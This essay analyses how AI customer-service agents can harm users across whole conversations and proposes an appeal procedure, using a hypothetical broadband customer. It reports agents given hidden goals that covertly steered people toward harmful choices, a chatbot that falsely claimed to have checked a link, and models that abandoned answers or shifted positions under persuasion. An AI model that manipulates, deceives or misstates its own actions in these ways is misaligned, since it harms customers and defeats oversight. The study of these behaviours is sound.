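A company could test single replies and find 98% of them acceptable, yet its agent could still give at least one unacceptable reply in a third of its longer chats. Researchers can't tell from complaints whether this happens, but they can find out by running many conversations and changing one thing at a time.

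### Why slips are not independent

A language model processes the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier messages, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later replies. Suppose the first mistake raises the chance of another from 2% to 20% per reply. A third of the chats still contain a mistake, because the chance stays at 2% until the first one occurs. But those chats now contain about three mistakes each on average, instead of 1.2.

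If the company instead measured its 2% across all the replies in real chats, a twenty-reply chat contains 0.4 slips on average. If slips come in groups of four, only 10% of such chats contain any. An error rate is therefore little help in estimating how many customers an agent affects unless the company explains how it counted.

A model's earlier errors seem to make its later replies worse only in some cases. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on radio dialogues, and in one condition replaced each model's earlier replies with correct ones. This brought the later replies of all nine models closer to the reference answers when the instructions were long and over-detailed, but made no difference on the same measure when the instructions were lighter.

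A model can also fail to use something from earlier in the conversation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of long tasks safely when the relevant safety rule was explicit, but that this rate fell by 12.4 percentage points when it had to retrieve the rule from a long history. Ana's remark about moving worked like such a rule, although nine turns is not a long history.

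Current models seem to do better in shorter conversations. *DailySafe* (2026) took 60 conversations about everyday risks and changed one early message in each. In one, the user wants to park in a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance and has given the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17% of trials when the early message created a danger, and in 85% when it didn't. The other three models showed a similar difference. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also graded the replies, which is a weakness of the study.

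If models usually notice a remark like Ana's, the agent's silence about the exit fee is more likely to come from the provider's instructions or a separate sales program than from a lapse by the model. But this is only weak evidence about her chat, because a physical danger is easier to recognise than an expensive contract.

### Misunderstandings that begin with an incomplete request

People rarely state everything they want in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how much this matters. They split up 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

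A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models and repeated each conversation ten times, for a total of more than 200,000. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces. When the same pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4o's results on four of the six tasks show how much repetition helped:

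| How the user gives the information | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The complete original instruction | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a recap of everything | 76.6 |

The models mainly became less reliable. Their best runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. They tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong attempts. Two customers who send an agent the same messages may therefore get very different service. If a company repeats a customer's questions once and gets a good answer, that is weak evidence that the customer got one too.

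The study measured failed tasks rather than harm. It also found no loss of performance in a translation task, where the model could handle each message separately, so an agent that answers unrelated questions may not get worse either. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse than their simulations, because real users change their minds and leave things out. That seems plausible, but real users can also object to a wrong answer, while the simulated user only supplied the next piece of the task.

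The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found that the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. For some models, the loss on Python coding tasks was only 10 to 20%.

Customer service agents often look up documents before they answer, which the original test didn't cover. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, added document searches and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, based on 750 factual questions. Answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. If Ana's agent searched the terms using only her latest message, her remark about moving would not have influenced what it found. The results also varied too much between models for anyone to apply an average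 from these studies to a particular company's agent. Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7 points out of 100 on average, while the highest-scoring model lost 5.4.

Researchers disagree about why models perform worse over many turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user intends. Developers can still reduce the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to recover 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. This may matter in a negligence claim like Moffatt's, because a company is easier to call careless if it ignored a known fault that it could have tested for and reduced.

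### Correcting the agent during the chat

A user who notices a misunderstanding can try to repair it during the conversation. In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied how people do this. Erdal searched a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models, found 24 in which users challenged an error over several turns, and analysed six of them closely.

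Some users told the chatbot the right answer. Others tested it with questions they could already answer, asked whether it had made something up, or complained. One user wanted a paragraph about a Canadian court case on a patient's right to refuse treatment. The chatbot falsely said the case was about a woman whom doctors had sterilised without her consent. In a new chat, it gave a different false story, about a teenager whose parents refused blood transfusions. The user then corrected the chatbot three times in a row.

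Another user kept getting wrong links to a laptop maker's website. The chatbot apologised and suggested the link had changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal calls this performative accountability. The model gives the kind of explanation a complaint calls for, but it has no memory of why it generated the earlier answer.

An agent's apology is therefore a poor substitute for an answer from someone who can change the result, and its explanation is poor evidence. If Ana asked the agent why it never mentioned the exit fee, it might reply that it had overlooked her plan to move, a plausible guess that the provider's records could contradict. Even an admission of error may mean little. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly denied that 9791 is a prime number, reversed its answer when the user asked if it was sure, and reversed it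 again when the user repeated the question.

People also give up on correcting mistakes. In a study Erdal cites, a robot conducted health surveys, and an elderly participant answered "ten" to one question. The robot failed to respond, then misheard the answer as "naught". When the question came up again, the participant said "nine" to move on. The survey data would contain the nine, which the participant did say, instead of the original ten. A chat log can mislead a reviewer in the same way if a customer accepts a wrong summary of her request because she is tired of correcting it.

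Erdal's 24 conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models may handle corrections better. Erdal found 19 of them by searching for repeated apologies, so the sample can't show how often repair fails. The users also all recognised the error, whereas Ana had no reason to correct the agent because she didn't know that anything was missing.

Laban and Hayashi recommend that when users get stuck, they ask the model to summarise everything they have told it, then take the summary to a new chat. This is sensible for finishing a task, but it splits the evidence of any harm between two logs, and the second begins with a summary the model wrote.

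### False premises that build up

In some conversations, a chatbot gradually comes to agree with something false. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (ICML 2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether interventions can limit this. They created nine simulated users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three conditions: periodic interventions to ground the chatbot, a single safety instruction, and no intervention. Two language models then graded how far the chatbot had confirmed the users' unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

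Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The researchers detected no difference between periodic grounding and the single instruction, but with only nine simulated users per condition, they could easily have missed a small one. The graders couldn't see the interventions, but the style of the replies gave some clues. A separate test identified the right condition from the chatbot's text in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. The pilot gives operators a reason to try such interventions, but it didn't test whether they prevent false beliefs in real people.

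In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked each model a question, gave it something to discuss or read, and then asked again to see whether its position had changed. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Reading had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts, and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

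The researchers also measured the models' behavior by giving them a task and recording which software tool they chose. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after the debates. In a related test with one-sided persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. This is a concern for agents that can sign customers up to contracts, because a company that checks only what its agent recommends at the start of a chat may not know what the agent will do later.

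A model that changes its position may have heard a good argument, so the new position isn't necessarily worse. In the debates, another model also tried to persuade it for ten rounds, which few broadband customers would do. Most importantly, Geng and colleagues measured the models' positions, not those of the people who use them. Their results show one way an agent could start to give inconsistent advice, but not that anyone would believe it.

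### Steering people towards a bad choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent can steer people by randomly assigning 233 participants to one of three agents based on GPT-4o. The first agent tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

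Some participants made decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to the agent for at least ten turns.

| | Helpful agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
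| Switched to the best purchase | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to a harmful emotional choice | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The list of tactics added little, so an operator might steer customers just by giving its agent a sales target. One of the harmful purchases resembled Ana's plan. It cost less at first than the best option, but came with subscription fees that eventually took the buyer over budget. Most participants who dealt with a manipulative agent found it helpful and mentioned no hidden motive, which fits the earlier point that steered customers may have no reason to complain.

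The experiment probably overstates what an ordinary sales agent does. The researchers gave the agents each participant's personality traits and told them to favour harmful options. The choices were hypothetical, the products had no brand names, and nobody lost money. A customer who has to pay for a tracker may think harder about it. But the experiment could also understate the effect, because GPT-4o is an old model and the participants had only one short conversation about each choice.

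More than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option even with the helpful agent, which had no hidden goal. So a reviewer who sees that a customer made a bad choice after a chat can't infer that the agent steered her.

### How often harm appears in real conversations

These experiments can't show how common such conversations are. The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million of them with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person ending up with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect her own values. A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

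The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

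The word "potential" matters because the researchers usually couldn't see what the user did next. They found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably a minimum, since people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to report it. The study covered single conversations with a general assistant, so it provides little evidence about sales agents or harm that builds up over months.

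Distortion usually came from the chatbot agreeing with the user, not from invented facts. In the most common pattern, users sought confirmation and built on it, and the problem grew as the conversation continued. An operator could argue that such users misled themselves. The Hamm court left open a similar question about leading questions. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. A company that relies on customer ratings to find bad conversations could therefore miss many of these.

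Users might deteriorate in ways that the text of a conversation doesn't show. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint in a medical journal, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that people can get worse through lost sleep, compulsive use or withdrawal from others even if no reply is overtly unsafe. They draw on clinical experience and other people's research, and did not run an experiment. They call for evaluations that follow the whole dialogue turn by turn, and for studies that ask users how certain they feel afterwards and how they sleep that night.

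They also warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two people can write similar things in very different states. This limits what a reviewer can conclude from a chat log in a case like Raine. The problem seems smaller in a contract dispute, where the log shows what the agent disclosed, though it can't show what the customer understood.

### Do graders agree about a whole conversation?

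A right to have someone review a whole conversation is of little use if the result depends on who reviews it. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's grades with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a loose test of agreement, because on a four-level scale, a grader who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". A one-level difference, such as between mild and moderate, could also decide whether someone gets a remedy.

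When severe harm is rare, many of the cases that even an accurate grader flags can be false. In 1.5 million conversations, a rate of 0.076% is 1,140 cases. If, hypothetically, the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those cases, or roughly two-thirds, would be false. A company therefore shouldn't treat an automated flag as proof that its agent harmed a particular customer, or the lack of one as proof that it didn't.

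Agreement between human reviewers can be just as misleading. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 sales chats, and each decides that five of them misled the customer:

| | Second reviewer: misleading | Second reviewer: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: misleading | 1 | 4 |
| First reviewer: acceptable | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 chats out of 100. But if the first reviewer upholds a customer's complaint, there is only a one-in-five chance that the second would too. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. Two reviewers who each picked five chats at random would agree on 90.5% on average, so kappa is

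(0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A body that reviews conversations should measure this on disputed chats, since those are the ones it has to decide. It could probably improve agreement by asking narrower questions. Two reviewers may disagree about whether Ana's chat was misleading overall, but they should agree that she mentioned a move and that the agent never stated the fee.

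### From simulations and averages to one person's claim

Simulated users can stand in for customers in a test of what the agent writes, but they can't show whether a real person would have relied on it, because they have no money to lose and no move to plan. Ana could use a simulation to argue that her provider should have known about a fault. If 1,000 simulated customers mentioned a move and the agent left out the exit fee in 600 of those chats, the provider would find it hard to argue that her case was a rare accident. The provider could object that the simulated customers didn't write like real ones, but it could check its own logs for better evidence of how often the agent leaves out the fee.

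An experiment with people can show that an agent causes bad choices on average, but not which bad choices it caused. In the purchase decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied, 614 of every 1,000 choices would move to a harmful option with the hidden-goal agent, and 283 with the helpful one. The hidden goal therefore accounts for 331 of the 614, or 54%, assuming it didn't steer anyone away from a harmful option they would otherwise have chosen. If it did, the share is higher.

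A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not, so 54% would be just enough if the court knew nothing else about the person. But the study's abstract gives slightly different rates for the same comparison, 62.3% and 35.8%, which lower the share to 43%. A claimant shouldn't win or lose because of this discrepancy. The calculation also treats everyone as average, though someone who had already chosen the harmful option before the chat has a much weaker claim than someone who asked the agent to help her avoid subscriptions.

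Average effects are more useful under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, under which the test is whether a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. A consumer association, a regulator or Ana could randomly assign volunteers to the provider's agent or to a version that states the exit fee, and compare how many in each group take the 24-month plan. A large difference would be good evidence that the omission was misleading.

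Replaying Ana's chat with the fee included could show what the agent would have written next, but not what she would have decided. Her claim for compensation would still depend on that decision.

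## How an appeal of a whole conversation could work

A conversation-level appeal reviews the whole conversation and its outcome rather than a single message or decision. None of the laws in the earlier sections sets out a procedure for one. Some operators may voluntarily review complaints about chats this way, but Ana has no general right to make her provider do it.

Even for automated decisions, there is little established practice to copy. Contestability and redress is one of the UK government's principles for AI. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, note that the government's first guidance for regulators, published in February 2024, included notably fewer standards and examples of good practice for this principle than for the others. But researchers have proposed useful parts of a procedure, and the EU already runs an appeals system for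 social media.

### What carries over from decisions

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, and sort such rights along two axes. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains them. On the first axis, a law can fix the details in advance, such as deadlines and forms, or merely state that the right exists and leave the details to others. On the second, it can guarantee only a process, or also give people grounds on which they can win. Applied to chats, the four combinations might look like this:

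| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details left open | Customers may contest a conversation | Customers may contest a conversation that misled them |
| Details fixed in advance | The provider must answer within 30 days | The provider must answer within 30 days and cancel any exit fee its agent didn't state |

This scheme doesn't require a decision, so it easily applies to whole conversations too. Article 22 of the GDPR belongs roughly in the top left, which is why an employee could hear Ana out and still refuse. The bottom right is best for Ana, but a fixed process with a broader ground for appeal, such as "misled by the conversation", would help more customers.

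*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between objections to a model's output, to how the model reached it, and to the model in general. In the paper's example, a model refuses loans to people who have taken career breaks. An applicant could contest her own refusal or the way the model treated her parental leave, and a regulator could contest the whole approach.

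In a conversation, each reply depends on everything that came before it. If *x*ₜ is the user's message in exchange *t* and *y*ₜ is the agent's reply, then

*y*ₜ = *M*(*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

Ana contests the whole sequence and the contract it led to, not any single *y*ₜ or the model in general. This is a fourth possibility. Leofante and colleagues' requirements still apply: an explanation, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and the ability to correct the problem. They set out these requirements in a position paper and had not built a complete system.

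Their requirement of grounds raises the question of what evidence is good enough. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, show that common explanations of a model reveal at most that it makes an error somewhere near the person's case. An applicant might learn, for example, that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That looks like a mistake, but her own refusal could still be right. They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

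- The system used wrong information about the person.
- It ignored other evidence that would have changed the result.
- Equally good models disagree about her.

The last kind has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a bank could have trained 100 equally good models, 30 of which would have approved the loan. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. So a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

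All three have counterparts in a conversation. An agent that misreads a request works from wrong information, and one that ignores a possible move leaves out relevant evidence. Disagreement appears when the same agent treats the same customer differently on another run. But Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want correct decisions, since a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. A provider that collects exit fees may not want what Ana wants. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence when interests conflict.

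In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes letting affected people test the system themselves. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among the resolved cases, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they got access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they didn't. This doesn't prove that access to evidence wins cases, because strong claims may also get access more easily, and Stewart coded all the cases alone. Stewart also describes five points at which a challenge can fail. A person may get no reason for the decision, no evidence to test the reason, nowhere to take the evidence, no standards for judging it, or no correction after winning.

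### How social media appeals work

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, has two stages of appeal. Article 20 requires platforms such as Facebook and TikTok to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after they remove a user's content, suspend an account or decline to remove something a user reported. They can't decide these complaints using software alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Platforms have to engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

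Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives figures for one such body from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Disputes received | Over 24,000 |
| Eligible disputes | About 12,400 |
| Decisions | 10,285 |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 |

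Decisions took 65 days on average. When the reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. People choose which decisions to dispute, so this figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than a third of the reviewed cases.

Account suspensions are the closest parallel to conversations, because a platform may suspend someone for a series of posts. To review a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It received over 5,000 eligible suspension disputes but got enough material to review fewer than 150. Some platforms argued that Article 21 doesn't cover repeated sharing of possibly violating content, but the centre rejects that argument. Even if the platforms cooperated, the last post might explain as little about a suspension as turn 12 does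 about Ana's contract, so an appeal of a whole conversation has to start with the full history.

The DSA itself doesn't help Ana, because its appeals cover what platforms do about users' content and accounts, while her complaint is about what a broadband provider's agent told her.

### The steps and their sources

The following procedure adapts these ideas to conversations. The steps marked "new" have no direct source in the proposals or laws.

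| Step | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The customer finds a clear link to the appeal | Lyons and colleagues; DSA Article 20 |
| Record | The provider preserves the full record | Stewart |
| Statement | The customer explains what she believed, why, and what she did | New, but builds on the right in GDPR Article 22 to express a point of view |
| Turn table | The reviewer lists claims, promises and omissions | New |
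| Overall impression | The reviewer judges what the whole chat led a careful customer to believe | Adapted from EU consumer law |
| Decision | A person with power to act decides and gives reasons | GDPR Article 22 for the person; DSA Article 20 for the reply |
| Remedy | The provider puts the harm right | Pi and Proctor; notice to other customers is new |
| Outside review | An independent body checks the result | DSA Article 21 |

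A replay of the conversation, which adapts Stewart's tests, is an optional addition for cases in which the agent's usual behaviour is in dispute.

### The way in and the deadline

A customer who doesn't know that anything went wrong won't look for an appeals page. The link to appeal should therefore appear where the harm becomes visible, which for Ana is the bill with the €324 charge. Next to the link, the company could ask whether an AI agent sold her the plan and offer to have a person review that conversation.

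The law needs to specify where this link goes. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress in telling users about outside bodies, despite a clear obligation. In August 2025 TikTok expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but when a network of these bodies asked about the changes in December, it got no reply.

Ana also needs a deadline she can meet. Stewart would give people 30 days after a decision to ask for access to the system, and the DSA's minimum is six months. Ana discovers the fee six months after the chat, so the first deadline would exclude her and the second might. Her time should start when she sees the charge. The provider can fairly object that it needs to know when a sale is final. One compromise would allow three months from discovery, but never more than 27 months from the sale. That covers every exit fee on a 24-month plan and still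 gives the provider a fixed end date. The provider could also limit each customer to one appeal and one outside review of a conversation, unless important new evidence turns up.

### Preserving the record

When Ana appeals, the provider should immediately preserve the full record. She can request her own data under Article 15 of the GDPR, but the reviewer also needs material she may not be entitled to see, including the general sales instructions.

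*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that a reviewer of an automated decision needs the original inputs, the circumstances at the time and the version of the system that made the decision. For Ana's chat, the circumstances include that day's price list and the other plans the agent could have offered. Without them, the reviewer couldn't tell whether a monthly plan was available when the agent recommended the 24-month one.

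Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that keeping so much information can conflict with privacy. Most customers never appeal, and their chats may mention an illness, a divorce or money problems. A provider can reduce the conflict by keeping only the chats that lead to a contract, restricting who can open them and deleting them when the 27 months end.

Sharing a record with an outside body raises another privacy problem. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content for most of the centre's first 343 eligible disputes about the platform. A YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two later agreed on how to share data, and YouTube sent its first content for review. The objection may have been sincere, but the delay hurt users. Operators and outside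 bodies should agree on data-sharing terms before the first appeal arrives.

### Ana's statement

Ana's statement should cover what she believed, which turn gave her that belief, what she did because of it, and what she would otherwise have done. She might write: "I thought I could leave without paying, because the agent called the plan flexible after I said I might move. So I accepted it. If I had known about the fee, I would have kept my old plan." She doesn't have to name a law or show that any sentence was false.

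Any customer who regrets a bargain could write the same thing, and a successful statement would soon circulate as a template. But the reviewer can check most of the statement, including whether the customer mentioned a move before she accepted. To limit repeated abuse, the DSA also lets platforms warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded complaints, and then temporarily stop processing their complaints.

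Honest mistakes of memory are harder to detect. Someone who has just received a bill for €324 may sincerely remember a belief that she never formed at the time. Evidence from before the bill is therefore stronger than the statement. In Ana's case, that includes her remark in turn 3 and anything else that shows she was considering a move, such as emails to a letting agent.

### Claims, promises and omissions

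The reviewer next goes through the chat and lists what the agent claimed, promised and left out:

| Turn | Claim or promise | Omission | What it adds to the impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None; Ana mentions a possible move | None yet | The cost of leaving matters to her |
| 5 | The plan is "flexible" | Leaving early costs money | The plan suits someone who may move |
| 9 | The linked terms apply | The amount of the exit fee | The terms are routine |
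| Just before 12 | €32 a month for 24 months | Leaving after six months would cost €324 | She will save €8 a month |

The reviewer should list an omission only if the law required the information or something earlier in the conversation made it relevant. Without this limit, the omissions column could include any fact the agent didn't mention, such as the weight of the router. The exit fee qualifies because turn 3 made it relevant.

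The agent made no explicit promise to Ana. If it had written that she could leave at any time without paying, the reviewer could decide the appeal on that sentence and skip the next step.

### Judging the overall impression

To judge the whole chat, the reviewer reads it up to Ana's acceptance and writes down what a reasonably careful customer would expect to pay for leaving after six months. If the answer is "nothing", the chat was misleading. If it is "something, but I don't know how much", the case is doubtful, and if it is "€324", Ana has no complaint about the fee. The reviewer should answer before reading her statement, because the fee is hard to ignore after reading about someone who had to pay it. In a doubtful case, a second reviewer should answer separately, since reviewers often disagree about whole conversations.

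The provider will reply that the agent linked to the terms. Leofante and colleagues favour computational argumentation for disputes like this. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. Ana's appeal begins with three:

- A: The agent misled Ana about leaving early.
- B: The agent linked to terms that state the fee. This attacks A.
- C: The agent had called the plan flexible after she mentioned a move, so a careful customer had no reason to check. This attacks B.

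A standard method accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats with the arguments that remain. Here it accepts C, rejects B, and then accepts A, so Ana wins. But the provider can add D, that a careful customer always reads a two-year contract. C and D attack each other, so every argument now has an attacker and the method accepts none of them. The reviewer still has to choose between C and D. The method is useful because it shows that the appeal depends on this choice, which the written reasons should explain.

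An organisation can make some of these choices in advance by setting clear rules. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that it turn its legal duties into precise rules before it uses a system, and that a reviewer check a contested decision against them. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline. A rule that cheaper seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale would address the authority's concerns.

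Ana's provider could require its agent to tell any customer who has mentioned a move what the exit fee is before they accept a plan. A reviewer could check in two minutes whether the agent did so. Aler Tubella and colleagues would let an organisation dismiss a complaint by showing that it followed rules the regulator had accepted. That goes too far for conversations, because an agent can follow every rule and still mislead someone. Ana should win if the agent broke the rule, but even if it didn't, the reviewer should still consider the overall impression the conversation gave.

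### A reviewer who can change the result

The reviewer must be able to cancel the fee without asking the sales department. The provider also shouldn't judge reviewers by how much money they save it.

Whoever decides the appeal can keep the reasons short, but should name the turns that mattered, describe the impression those turns created, answer the other side's best argument and explain the remedy. Ana can then decide whether to take the complaint further, and the provider's engineers learn what to change. Over time, published summaries without personal details would also show other customers what counts as misleading.

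Companies will object to the cost. Suppose a review takes 45 minutes and an hour of the reviewer's time costs €40, so each appeal costs €30. The cost per chat then depends on how many customers appeal:

| Appeals per 1,000 chats | Cost per chat |
|---|---|
| 1 | €0.03 |
| 5 | €0.15 |
| 40 | €1.20 |

Stewart estimates two to five GDPR access requests a year per 1,000 people covered, and about 40 US credit-report disputes a year per 1,000 consumers. These rates are per person, so they are only a rough guide to rates per conversation. The forecast the CFPB cited put a bank chatbot's savings at about $0.70 per conversation. Appeals would cost a small part of those savings at the lower rates and more than the full amount at the highest.

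A rate as high as 40 per 1,000 would suggest that the agent was misleading many customers or that many had heard they could get a fee cancelled, and the provider would want to know which. The provider could also save money by reviewing similar appeals together. Once a reviewer has decided that "flexible" was misleading to a customer who had mentioned a move, the next 50 appeals about the same wording should take much less than 45 minutes each.

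### Remedies for Ana and for others

People harmed by AI often get a response without a remedy. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a public database. In 54% of them, someone publicly acknowledged the harm, for example through a company statement or a protest. Only 25% involved any remedy, and 6% mentioned compensation. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it probably misses many private refunds, and a language model did most of the labeling. But the gap is large enough that an appeal procedure should specify remedies instead of leaving them to the company.

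Pi and Proctor list several forms of redress from human-rights law, including restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation and guarantees that the harm won't happen again. The right choice depends on the harm:

| Harm | First choice | If that comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Steered commitment | Cancel the contract or the fee | Repay the loss |
| Misunderstanding | Reverse what the agent did and correct the record | Compensate for costs and lost time |
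| Subtle misinformation | Send a clear correction | Compensate for what the person did because of the false belief |

For Ana, the reviewer could undo the sale, which is worth €276 to her. The provider should also change the agent's instructions.

If the agent left out the fee in Ana's chat, it may have done the same with other customers who mentioned a move. The provider can search its stored sales chats for these customers and offer those still under contract a month to leave without a fee. This helps people who would never have appealed, including some who haven't lost anything yet.

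But this duty could make Ana's appeal harder to win, because a provider that might otherwise refund €276 will resist if the refund obliges it to write to 5,000 customers. It would be better to separate the two decisions. The reviewer would decide only Ana's case, and the duty to search would begin only after, say, three successful appeals on the same point.

### When the record is missing

If the provider has lost the chat, the reviewer can't fill in the turn table. Stewart would shift the burden of proof to an organisation that fails to keep the evidence. Courts and tribunals can already draw an adverse inference, as in *Moffatt*, but Ana can't be sure they will. A fixed presumption in the user's favour would be more predictable. How strong it should be depends on when the chat disappeared:

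| When the provider deleted the chat | What the reviewer presumes |
|---|---|
| After Ana appealed | Her account of the chat is correct unless strong evidence contradicts it |
| Before she appealed, but within the 27 months | Her account is correct if it is specific and fits the surviving documents |
| After the 27 months | Nothing |

The presumption should cover only what the agent wrote and what Ana told it. She would still have to explain what she would have done if she had known about the fee, because the missing chat couldn't have shown that.

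A dishonest customer might falsely claim that the agent made a promise. The provider can protect itself by keeping the chat, which costs very little, or with other documents, such as a contract summary that states the fee. The last row of the table matters for privacy, because without it the presumption would give companies a reason to keep every conversation forever.

Appeals Centre Europe has tried a version of this on a large scale. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 72% of its decisions. Counting both these and the cases it reviewed, users won 88% of the time. But a default decision doesn't restore anyone's account, and the centre hears every week from users frustrated by the process. Platforms lose nothing by staying silent if they can also ignore the result, so a presumption in Ana's favour will change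 her provider's behaviour only if it leads to a refund.

### Replaying Ana's chat

The provider may argue that Ana's chat was a rare accident. A replay can test this by rerunning the agent from a chosen turn, with one thing changed, to see how often the outcome differs.

The tester keeps the first three turns of Ana's chat, including her remark about moving, and lets the agent continue from there. Ana's later messages might not fit the new replies, so a second language model plays a customer in her situation. The tester runs the chat 100 times with the agent's original instructions. Then the tester adds an instruction to state the exit fee to anyone who mentions a move, and runs it another 100 times. Graders who don't know which instructions the agent had count a run as misleading if the agent recommends the 24-month plan without stating the fee. Suppose these are the results:

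| Instructions | Misleading runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 62 | 38 |
| Corrected | 18 | 82 |

The difference is 44 percentage points. Since another 200 runs would give slightly different numbers, the tester also calculates a margin of error, which at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.12.

The true difference is therefore probably between 32 and 56 points. Ana's experience was not a rare accident, and changing the instructions would have prevented many chats like hers. The provider still has more to fix, because the corrected agent misleads roughly one in six simulated customers.

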